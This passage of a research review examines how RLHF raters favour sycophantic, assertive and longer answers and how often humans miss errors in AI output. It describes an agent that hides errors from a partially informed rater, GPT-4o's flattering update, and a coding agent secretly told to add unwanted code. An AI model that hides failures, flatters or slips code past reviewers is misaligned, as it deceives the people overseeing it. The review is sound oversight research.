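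Some of this preference for agreeable answers is sensible, because users are often right. When users made valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer was favoured by about 14 points in both the Anthropic and the Chatbot Arena data. The preference is more worrying when the user is wrong, and the three datasets differ in those cases. For invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and the Anthropic raters by 3.4, while the Community Alignment annotators favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3.

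These results weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because raters like flattery. Training could still amplify agreement, since a reward model trained mostly on comparisons where the user is right may learn to reward agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it by training a model on the human comparisons.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user was mistaken. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of questions. The researchers then drew several answers from a separate model and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where endorsing answers had scored higher and reduced it on the rest. The same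 reward model can therefore make a model more truthful on most questions but less truthful on a large minority.

### Assertiveness

People may also take confidence as a sign of accuracy. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by giving language models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowd workers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, marked the outputs for several kinds of error. Hosking and colleagues served as the "experts" in the comparison and checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves. The table gives the share of outputs in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

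| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The experts found the most errors in the authoritative outputs, where the crowd workers found the fewest. Even if every error the crowd workers marked was real, they caught about one in eleven of the errors in the authoritative outputs, one in five in the ordinary ones and just over half in the cautious ones. These figures are rough because the experts checked only a sample and knew what the study was about. The cautious outputs also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong.

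The crowd workers had little time to check each pair of outputs. They earned £0.60 per pair and a median of more than £13 an hour, which works out at under three minutes to check both outputs for every kind of error. Looking up each claim would have taken much longer.

Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive answers were and the overall quality scores people gave them, though better answers may just sound more assertive. They also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. They call this evidence preliminary, which is fair because the models differed in many other ways.

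*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Xie and colleagues that models trained to imitate examples tend towards well-calibrated confidence, while models trained to maximise a reward become overconfident. The paper's own test asked six models to judge an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence either was unrelated to whether they were right or tended to be higher when they were wrong. If that also holds on other tasks, a rater who trusts a confident tone is relying on a poor signal. Neither result shows that human ratings caused the overconfidence.

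### Length, formatting and citations

Length is the easiest of these features to measure. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with RLHF on three sets of preferences. On WebGPT, the only set with comparisons made by hired raters, training lengthened the average answer from 100 tokens to 230. When they compared answers within narrow bands of length, only 2% of the total gain in reward remained, so almost all of it came with the move to longer answers. The share that remained was 27% for a set of artificial preferences and 53% for technical answers ranked by upvotes.

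Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT questions, the resulting model beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. AI judges made these comparisons, and they may also favor longer answers. The result shows that training with no information about correctness can raise the reward and even the win rate. It doesn't show that the answers got worse, since a longer answer can also be more informative.

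The preference for length varies between groups of people. *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing answers about scientific literature, measured the effect of length on its users' choices as 0.141, where zero means no effect. The corresponding figures were 0.25 for Chatbot Arena and 0.33 for Search Arena, which compares models that search the web. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) later analyzed SciArena votes and found no significant effect of length.

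Raters also differ considerably in how they respond to citations, and unsupported citations do not persuade everyone. *Search Arena* (2025) found that users preferred answers with more citations. According to SciArena, this held whether or not the cited pages supported the claims. SciArena's own users preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attached to claims. In the 2026 analysis, a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 points.

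Reward models can distort preferences that people hold only weakly. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, more structured, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep the rest the same. They then compared people's choices with those of four reward models. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and clearly positively with the reward models' choices (+0.36). On jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from those of the majority of human raters more than half the time.

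The training data may explain this. When only one of two answers used jargon, raters had chosen that one 54.4% of the time; for structured formatting, such as lists, the figure was 65.5%. Raters may choose an answer that contains jargon because it is expert, but a reward model trained on such examples can learn to score jargon itself highly. In that case, more careful raters would help less than training examples in which jargon doesn't indicate quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues added such examples, and the reward model's disagreement with people over jargon fell by 17 points.

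Developers have known about length bias for years, and newer reward models reflect that. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model favoured wordy answers to mathematics questions, while state-of-the-art ones could overcorrect and penalise them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that suppressing one feature, such as length, may redirect training to another that correlates with it. The 2023 measurements of length bias are therefore mostly outdated, but the mechanism behind them could still operate through features that developers haven't thought to measure.

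### When raters see only part of the work

In the studies so far, raters saw the complete output. But an AI agent that installs software or searches the web does much of its work out of sight, and even a careful rater may see only a log or a final report. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what RLHF rewards in that situation. They assume that a rater uses the visible evidence to form a belief about what probably happened and scores the work by its expected value under that belief. Training then favours the behaviour that looks best to the rater, which may not be the best behaviour.

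One of their examples, which uses invented numbers, is an agent that installs a program and can suppress error messages. An attempt succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6 points to the user, a failure with a visible error is worth −2, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −3 because the user discovers the problem later. When the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent skipped the installation, which is worth 0, and a 10% chance that it hid a failure, so the rater gives an empty log a score of −0.3.

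| Behaviour | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 2 | 2 |
| Install and hide errors | 1.5 | 2.85 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −0.3 |

Training on this rater's judgements would teach the agent to hide errors. Hiding them would stop helping the agent only if the rater believed that at least two thirds of empty logs meant a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues define two ways for this to go wrong, each in comparison with the behaviour that is truly best:

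- *Deceptive inflation* means that raters overestimate the work by more on average, and that it looks better to them as a result. Hiding errors is an example.
- *Overjustification* means that raters underestimate the work by less, but that its true value falls. Suppose a rater assumes that silence means the agent did nothing. The agent may then print a long log that the user doesn't want, just to prove that it did the job.

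They prove that when no behaviour both looks best and is best, training that finds the best-looking behaviour must produce at least one of these failures. The gap between how good the work looks and how good it is equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Switching from the best behaviour to the best-looking one raises the appearance and lowers the true value. This widens the gap, so the average overestimate must have grown, the average underestimate must have shrunk, or both.

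The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, perfect training and a rater whose observations follow predictably from what happened. It compares the trained model with an ideal one, so it doesn't show that RLHF makes a model worse than it was before training. It also doesn't show how large either failure will be. "Deceptive" refers to the rater's false belief, and the agent in the example needs no intention to deceive.

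The theorem still helps separate causes. In this example, the problem is that the log doesn't contain the answer, not that the rater is careless, gullible or less able than the model. More time with the same log wouldn't help. The rater needs access to the system or a way to test whether the program runs.

### Paid raters, ordinary users and the GPT-4o update

Paid raters usually work from instructions and judge answers to other people's requests, while ordinary users judge answers to their own questions, often without knowing the answer, and aren't paid to check. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where people compare chatbots, cautions that some users may vote on length, tone or formatting without reading both answers carefully. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers,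 because that person may believe a misconception in the prompt.

Worse taste among users does not fully explain the difference. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that people comparing chatbots on public sites did not favour politeness, although raters in other datasets did. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data, the crowd workers who rated for Anthropic favoured agreeable answers slightly more overall than visitors to Chatbot Arena did. The visitors' preference for agreement stood out on moral and personal claims where the user was wrong.

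The best-known failure involving user feedback came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's own account, reports that the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

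The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before the launch, the new model's results on OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It gave the users' approval more weight than the experts' unease and released the model. This is good evidence that user ratings can be misleading and can lead a developer to make a bad decision.

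The episode is much weaker evidence about correctness. OpenAI published no figures on whether the updated model made more factual mistakes or whether users caught fewer of them. It also changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so we don't know how much the thumbs-up data contributed. The flaw was obvious enough that the company acted within three days, but a model that had become slightly better at defending wrong answers might have passed the same tests and stayed in use.

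### When tests and AI judges supply the reward

Developers now take much of the reward from sources other than human ratings. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI says it weighs whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its written rules and liked by users. How much the evidence above matters therefore depends on the task.

If a complete and reliable test exists, raters' taste no longer affects whether an answer is judged correct. A program that fails the test gets no reward for confident comments or tidy formatting, as in the first row of the table of invented weights. Raters' limited time stops mattering too, since a computer can run thousands of tests. Shapira and colleagues note that if a reward based on such a test still favours wrong answers, the problem is how someone specified the test, not people's preferences.

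But few tests are complete. If two programs pass and one of them fails on an input that nobody tried, training rewards both equally, and it will favour the faulty kind if that is easier for the model to write. The two easy tests in Wen and colleagues' programming task were an extreme case. Lang and colleagues' argument also applies here, because it doesn't depend on the rater being a person, and a test suite also checks only part of what a program does. The flaws that remain after training are then the ones that the tests miss. A test of the final answer also doesn't check whether the explanation is sound.

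For essays, advice and other work without a test, an AI judge can replace or supplement human raters. It doesn't get tired, and developers can give it the full source text and explicit criteria. But its preferences come from its training and those criteria. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three leading models of early 2025 chose the more sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. Replacing human raters with these models would therefore have rewarded flattery more. The models are now old, and the finding doesn't show how accurately newer ones judge.

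Grading rules can encourage sycophancy even when nobody intends them to. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI model write rules for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Under the rules for social harmony, judges were to reward answers that avoid contentious corrections, even when the user has the facts wrong. The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, on the verdicts of judges using rules for a value or its opposite. After 1,000 steps, models trained towards the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained towards the opposites and 37.9% for those trained with a neutral judge. The gap between the first two groups had grown steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10.

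That is a small effect, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues had searched for values likely to produce it. When they picked 20 values at random, the effects went in both directions. Written rules have a practical advantage over human taste, because a developer can read them before training and delete the sentence that penalises corrections. A preference the judge model learned in its own training is harder to find, and changing the rules may not remove it.

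## How often do readers miss errors in AI-written answers?

Researchers who know which answers are wrong can count how many of them readers accept. Results range from less than a tenth to about two thirds. Wen and colleagues' reading task, which limited people to three minutes per question, is at the high end. Other studies used experts, allowed more time or supplied better sources, and people did much better in some of them. The studies also counted different things, so part of the range comes from differences in measurement rather than in how carefully people read.

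### Two early studies

For *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues took 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and gave them to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They checked the answers sentence by sentence and found at least one error in 52% of them.

They then gave eight of the questions to 12 programmers, 11 of them students. Each question came with ChatGPT's answer and one written by a person, and five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong. Participants had 20 minutes in total and got through about five questions, or roughly two minutes per answer. They could search the web, read documentation and run code, but they couldn't look the question up on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT.

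The participants failed to identify 39% of the wrong ChatGPT answers. This figure is rough because they judged only 56 pairs of answers. If about 35 of those pairs included a wrong ChatGPT answer, the standard error is around 8 percentage points. An answer counted as wrong if it contained even one false sentence, so some of the errors they missed may have been minor.

Seven participants said afterwards that the clear, thorough explanations had convinced them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between knowing a topic and catching the errors. With only 12 participants, they could easily have missed a real link.

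Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one about 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong, compared with five in eight of all the ChatGPT answers in the study. The sample is too small to show that people favoured wrong answers, but choosing between two answers clearly didn't filter them out. In RLHF, the reward model learns from such choices.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for a level of difficulty at which people could reliably check AI answers themselves. They collected answers from 32 models on five kinds of task: additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and practical jobs such as rearranging a timetable. People recruited online, mostly non-experts, then marked answers as correct, incorrect or evasive, or said they were unsure.

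Easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were the only questions on which participants rarely accepted wrong answers. Both are simple to check. For an anagram, anyone can compare the letters of the proposed word with the puzzle. On other tasks, participants missed errors even when the questions were easy. The models made more mistakes as questions got harder, but participants did not reject more answers, even though they could tell which questions were hard. The news site Futurism reported that participants misjudged 10% to 40% of answers. That range appears to include correct answers judged wrong as well as wrong answers judged correct, so it is not the rate at which participants accepted wrong answers.

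Model size had a less direct effect. The older models that had not been trained to follow instructions often gave non-answers, which are hard to mistake for correct answers. Larger models and those trained on human feedback got more questions right, but they also replaced many of these non-answers with plausible wrong answers. This gave readers more errors to catch, so they could miss more even if they were as good at catching them as before. Zhou and colleagues plotted people's mistakes against question difficulty, so their results don't show that the same reader misses a larger share of a larger model's errors.

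The newest models in that study date from 2023, and it excluded models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), which had people evaluate several models over three rounds, also concluded that fluent writing and citations can hide factual errors from evaluators. Studies in medicine and mathematics provide more precise numbers for newer models.

### Doctors given wrong advice

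Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians in dermatology, 43 of whom had finished their specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own answer. CORA ran on Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and the researchers did not plant its errors.

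CORA raised the physicians' average accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 cases, a physician had the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians kept the right answer in 31 of these cases (65%). They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when none of the citations seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did.

Relying on the citations was reasonable, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most physician raters found a supporting citation and on 66% of the others. But a check that works on average can still fail badly on wrong answers that come with a convincing source. The contrast between 8 of 23 and 23 of 25 may overstate the citations' effect. Chanda and colleagues did not assign citations at random, and wrong answers with convincing citations may have been more common on questions where physicians were less sure of themselves.

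The physicians also rejected good advice. They kept a wrong answer 61 times when CORA's was right, compared with 31 times when they kept a right answer and CORA's was wrong. The study's counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting all its answers.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary medical resources as well as recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three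 of the six cases.

Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their leading diagnoses were right 90.5% and 76.1% of the time, respectively. Both groups had the same advice on three of the six cases, so the difference probably comes from the other three. If all of it does, flawed advice lowered the share of right diagnoses on those cases by about 29 points, or 37 after the trial's statistical adjustment.

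That is a large loss for trained people with more than 12 minutes per case. But it doesn't measure how often they accepted wrong recommendations, because they could ignore ChatGPT and would have got some cases wrong anyway. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises an earlier study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy below the unaided level.

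Experience offers some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were categories for images, with no written argument to examine, so the experiment is better evidence about trust in AI advice than about how people read AI-written answers.

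### Mathematicians grading faulty proofs

The best evidence comes from competition mathematics. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges graded 5,062 proofs written by six AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. About 57% of the proofs were wrong, and none of the errors had been planted.

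Two judges independently graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs with probability $p$, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so $(1-p)^2 + p^2 = 0.904$ and $p$ is about 5%. This error rate includes both missed flaws and correct proofs marked wrong. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. If all disagreements arose this way, and the double-graded proofs were typical of the rest, judges missed the flaws in about 9% of wrong proofs.

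The true figure could be higher. A subtle error that fools one expert is likely to fool another, and this method counts their agreement as success even when both miss the error. The judges also had unusually good conditions. They had official solutions where these existed and could decline proofs that were too convoluted or outside their expertise. After the first several hundred proofs, they also received an AI model's notes on possible problems. They still worked quickly, averaging about 430 judgements each in four weeks.

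*QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how well AI models grade university-level proofs, gives another example of people catching an error. One problem asked for a proof of a false statement in algebra. The human evaluators noticed that the statement was false and gave the supposed proofs zero, while the AI judges accepted them. But this was only one problem, and a false statement is easier to notice than a gap in an otherwise sound argument.

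Research mathematics is harder to judge because often only a few people know the area. The *First Proof* project tests AI systems on solved but unpublished research problems, and mathematicians referee the results much as they would for a journal. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), about 30 experts graded 39 AI-written proofs at a meeting in June, with two or three referees for each proof.

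The referees noticed that AI systems often worked through routine steps in great detail but skipped the hardest ones. In some proofs, the systems wrote that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", or cited a paper that did not contain the result. One submission relied on a lemma that the system had wrongly attributed to the literature. The referees constructed a counterexample, and all three recommended rejection. A reader without their knowledge might well have trusted the citation.

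This shows that experts can catch such errors, but not how many they miss, because there is no better verdict to compare theirs with. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the referees' reports, which identified 24 errors, as the gold label when testing automatic checkers on 16 of these proofs. Any error that every referee overlooked would not be counted in that test.

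Better models make the miss rate harder to measure. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the third *First Proof* batch, released in October, again used 30 experts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed seven of ten problems, and the best system, ProofCouncil, passed nine. Proofs could pass with small errors that were easy to fix. When a system fails only one problem in ten, referees see very few seriously flawed proofs, so a reliable estimate of how often they miss serious flaws would need far more proofs and far more of the experts' time.

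Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that a checking tool from his own group found mistakes that an earlier review had missed in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. According to Liu, an OpenAI model did that earlier review, so the finding doesn't show how often mathematicians would have missed the mistakes.

### Comparing the conditions

| Study | Evaluators | Time and sources | Errors | Result |
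|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kabir and colleagues | 12 programmers, mostly students | About 2 minutes per answer; web search, running code | Natural | Missed 39% of wrong answers |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mostly non-experts | Online survey | Natural | Few error rates low enough to be safe |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians in dermatology | Sources chosen by the AI system | Natural | Gave up 35% of right answers when the AI was wrong |
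| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 44 physicians trained in AI use | 75 minutes for 6 cases; ordinary medical resources | Planted | Right leading diagnosis fell from 90.5% to 76.1% |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | 13 olympiad-level judges | About 430 judgements each in four weeks; official solutions, AI notes | Natural | About 5% of verdicts wrong |

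Expertise seems to help most when evaluators can work out the answer to the particular question themselves. In the dermatology study, the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong in 44 cases, and the physicians did not reach the right answer in any of them, despite their specialist knowledge.

The effect of extra time is hard to isolate. The olympiad judges had no two-minute limit, but they also had stronger backgrounds than the student programmers and often had an official solution, so comparing the two groups can't show how much another ten minutes would have helped the programmers. The trial in Pakistan suggests that 12 minutes and access to references don't prevent large losses, at least when physicians choose what to look up.

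Sources help more when someone other than the model chose them. An official solution shows a judge what a correct proof needs, independently of the model's answer. CORA's citations came from the same system as its answer, so if CORA misread something, it could produce both a wrong answer and a source that seemed to support it. The programmers could search the web for independent sources, but they had to know which claims to doubt and had little time to check them.

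How much an evaluator's own knowledge can help depends on whether errors are natural or planted. Models tend to make mistakes on questions that people also find hard. In the dermatology counts, physicians working alone were right in 73% of the cases where CORA was right, but in only 52% of the cases where it was wrong. Researchers who plant an error can put it in a case that most physicians would otherwise get right. That makes the harm easy to measure but may misrepresent ordinary use, where the questions an AI system gets wrong are often hard for its evaluator too.

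### Why the rates cannot be averaged

A single study can produce very different rates depending on what goes in the denominator. From the dermatology data one can calculate at least three:

- Physicians gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they had one and CORA was wrong, or 35%.
- Their final answer was wrong in 61 of all 92 cases where CORA was wrong, or 66%.
- They changed a right answer to a wrong one in 23 of all 736 decisions, or 3%.

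All three figures come from the same physicians answering the same set of questions. None is exactly a false positive rate, because a physician can reject CORA's wrong answer and choose a different wrong one. Averaging the 3% here with the 39% from the programming study would be meaningless.

The last kind of rate can make review look very safe. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists made harmful errors by adopting wrong AI output in 0.2% of all readings. But the AI output may have been correct in most readings. If it was wrong in 2% of them, for example, pathologists would have adopted one in ten of its errors. The 0.2% is still useful to a hospital that wants to know how often this kind of harm occurs with that system, but it doesn't measure how well pathologists detect errors. It could rise with a less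 accurate system even if pathologists became no more trusting.

The studies also used different standards for deciding which answers were wrong. For the programmers, one false sentence made an answer wrong, while the physicians' answers counted as correct if they matched an answer key. The olympiad estimate relies on a second judge, who may miss the same errors as the first. Averaging the results would also weight tasks arbitrarily, based on which ones researchers happened to study.

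Comparisons within one study are more informative than comparisons across studies, because the evaluators, the questions and the definition of a miss stay much the same. They support the narrower conclusions that flawed advice lowers the accuracy even of physicians who have trained to question it, and that experience reduces this effect without eliminating it. The only dependable way to learn the miss rate for a new task is to test its actual evaluators on outputs with known errors, with their usual time limits and sources.

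## How often do reviewers miss bugs planted in AI-written code?

In June 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI published a test of the people who rated code for ChatGPT. They gave these reviewers programs with planted bugs, mainly to find out whether an AI critic could help them. Without help, the reviewers caught substantially fewer of the bugs than AI models did. The comparison is outdated because the models are long out of date, but the human results are less so because people's ability to read code has changed far less than the models' has.

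### How contractors planted the bugs

The programs came from OpenAI's RLHF data. McAleese and colleagues kept ChatGPT answers that were at least half Python by line count and took the largest block of code from each. Contractors then planted the bugs and were supposed to replace any that a critic caught in all three attempts.

This was a mild filter. If a critic catches a bug with probability $q$ on each independent attempt, the bug survives the filter with probability $1-q^3$. A bug that the critic catches half the time survives in 87.5% of cases, and one that it catches 90% of the time survives in 27%. McAleese and colleagues didn't strictly enforce the rule, but they still found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler, both for themselves and for the critics.

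Edits might also leave traces unrelated to the bug, such as a change of style. To check, the researchers trained models to tell altered programs from untouched ones. Small models struggled, which suggests that the edits left no obvious trace.

The reviewers came from the same pool of contractors who rated outputs for ChatGPT's training, and reported a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code and look things up in reference manuals. They could also decline a program, but did so only 4% of the time. They took a median of about 50 minutes to write each critique, around five times as long as Wen and colleagues' evaluators had for a program. Other contractors then judged whether each critique pointed out the planted bug. These contractors knew about the bug but not who had written the critique.

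### What people and models caught

McAleese and colleagues show the human catch rate only as a bar on a chart, without the number, so any exact percentage quoted from the study is an estimate from the bar's height. Another of their charts shows the AI critics catching roughly 70% to 80% of the bugs, which means they missed two or three in ten. The human reviewers missed substantially more.

The test did not consistently favour either the AI critics or the human reviewers. The contractors had discarded some bugs because a critic found them too easily, which made the test harder for critics. On the other hand, the best critic was CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained mostly on bugs planted in the same way. But ordinary ChatGPT, which had no such training and was only told to write a critique, also caught many more bugs than the reviewers did.

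To find out why, McAleese and colleagues read through the human critiques. They thought that three causes explained most of the gap, in this order:

1. The reviewers wrote shorter reviews, with fewer comments.
2. They sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library.
3. Some of the bugs were just hard to spot.

This ranking is a judgement from reading the critiques, and nobody tested it, for example by paying reviewers to write more. If it is right, the main reason reviewers missed the planted bugs was not that they were unable to find them. A reviewer may reasonably stop after finding one serious fault, which may not be the planted bug.

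The first cause also complicates the comparison with models. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the planted bug, but also more likely to include trivial or false complaints. Some of the models' lead may therefore come from listing more possible faults. They also say that some people could surely outperform the models, and that their contractors represent the people who did this work for OpenAI, not the best reviewers.

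### A path check that looks right

In one example from the study, GPT-4 wrote a short program that works in every obvious test but is still unsafe. The program was supposed to open a file only if the file is inside a folder called `/safedir`. It first converts the requested path to its full form, which removes steps such as `..` ("go up one folder"), and then uses Python's `startswith()` to check whether the result begins with the characters `/safedir`.

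| Requested path | Path that the program checks | What happens | Should it open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/safedir/report.txt` | `/safedir/report.txt` | Opens | Yes |
| `/home/notes.txt` | `/home/notes.txt` | Refused | No |
| `/safedir/../home/notes.txt` | `/home/notes.txt` | Refused | No |
| `/safedir_private/keys.txt` | `/safedir_private/keys.txt` | Opens | No |
| `/safedir/shortcut`, a link to a file elsewhere | `/safedir/shortcut` | Opens | No |

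A careful reviewer might try the first three paths, see the right result each time and approve the program. The program gets the fourth wrong because `startswith()` compares characters, not folders, so a different folder whose name begins the same way passes the check. It gets the fifth wrong because converting a path to its full form doesn't show where a link leads. Nobody planted these flaws, but researchers have since planted silent defects like them in laboratory tests.

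CriticGPT identified both problems. It recommended `os.path.commonpath()`, which compares whole folder names, or some more robust method. That function would correctly refuse `/safedir_private`, because the two paths share only the top-level folder. But it doesn't follow links either, so a reviewer who made only that change would have fixed just one of the two problems. CriticGPT also exaggerated some minor issues, such as the program opening files only for reading. The reviewer still had to work out which complaints mattered and whether the proposed fix was complete.

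### What reviewers did with a critic's help

To test teams of humans and AI, McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a review form already filled in with CriticGPT's comments. Contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often edited them or added their own. These teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than unaided people and caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone. They were less likely to report nonexistent problems than CriticGPT alone, but more likely to do so than unaided people.

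On natural flaws, other contractors preferred the team's critique to an unaided person's in 60.4% of comparisons, and preferred CriticGPT's in 62.8%. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), describes the first result as people with help outperforming those without it 60% of the time. This figure measures preference between two critiques, where 50% would mean no difference, and the contractors were also judging things like brevity and usefulness. The announcement's wording could easily be misread as meaning that people with help found 60% more bugs.

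McAleese and colleagues also tried the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these tasks didn't involve code. When the critic claimed to have found a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique beside it. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In a separate check, second raters without a critique rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly.

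Even the 6% is informative, because these answers had already entered the training data with top marks. But the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a fault, so the two figures don't show that it made raters four times as good at finding faults. If the critic reported faults in half of the answers, for example, contractors would have confirmed faults in 12% of all the answers. Some contractors may also have accepted a complaint that was wrong, since they had no gold label to check it against. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing problems that a model had hallucinated.

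Seeing a critique of each solution did not significantly help contractors judge answers to difficult programming contest problems. They had 20 minutes to say which of two solutions passed the tests, without running the code, and they did worse as the problems got harder. McAleese and colleagues suspect the critiques didn't help because this early critic wrote only one per solution, whereas ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution at all. Another possibility is that critiques help most when a reviewer has overlooked something that one sentence can point out, as in the path check, and less when the reviewer would have to solve the problem to know whether the critique is right.

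### Short programs and unusual bugs

The altered answers averaged about 400 tokens, or a few dozen lines of code. Reviewers never had to follow a change across several files or navigate a large project, and McAleese and colleagues didn't study bugs that spread over many parts of a program. Fifty minutes for a few dozen lines is also more than most working reviewers can spend. These conditions probably made the bugs easier to find than similar ones in a large project.

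The choice of bugs has the opposite effect. The planted bugs were harder to spot than natural flaws, so the miss rate may be too high for ordinary ChatGPT code of that time. When OpenAI trained CriticGPT mainly on planted bugs, without the later search for better critiques, it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. It found planted bugs better than ordinary ChatGPT did, but it was no better at covering natural flaws. So a reviewer's score on planted bugs may also be a poor guide to how that reviewer handles a model's own mistakes.

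McAleese and colleagues also didn't test whether training on ratings made with a critic's help produces a better model. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training, but warned that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own.

OpenAI's later work confirms that the short programs were a serious limit. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that research such as CriticGPT addressed simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical deployment. Their newer AI reviewer could read a whole project and run its code, and by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

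*Coding With "Enemy"* (2026) provides some evidence about how people do in longer work. More than 100 developers worked for about five hours with a coding agent secretly told to add unwanted code, and 94% did not notice. When a monitor gave warnings, 56% still accepted the code.

### Insecure code and misplaced confidence

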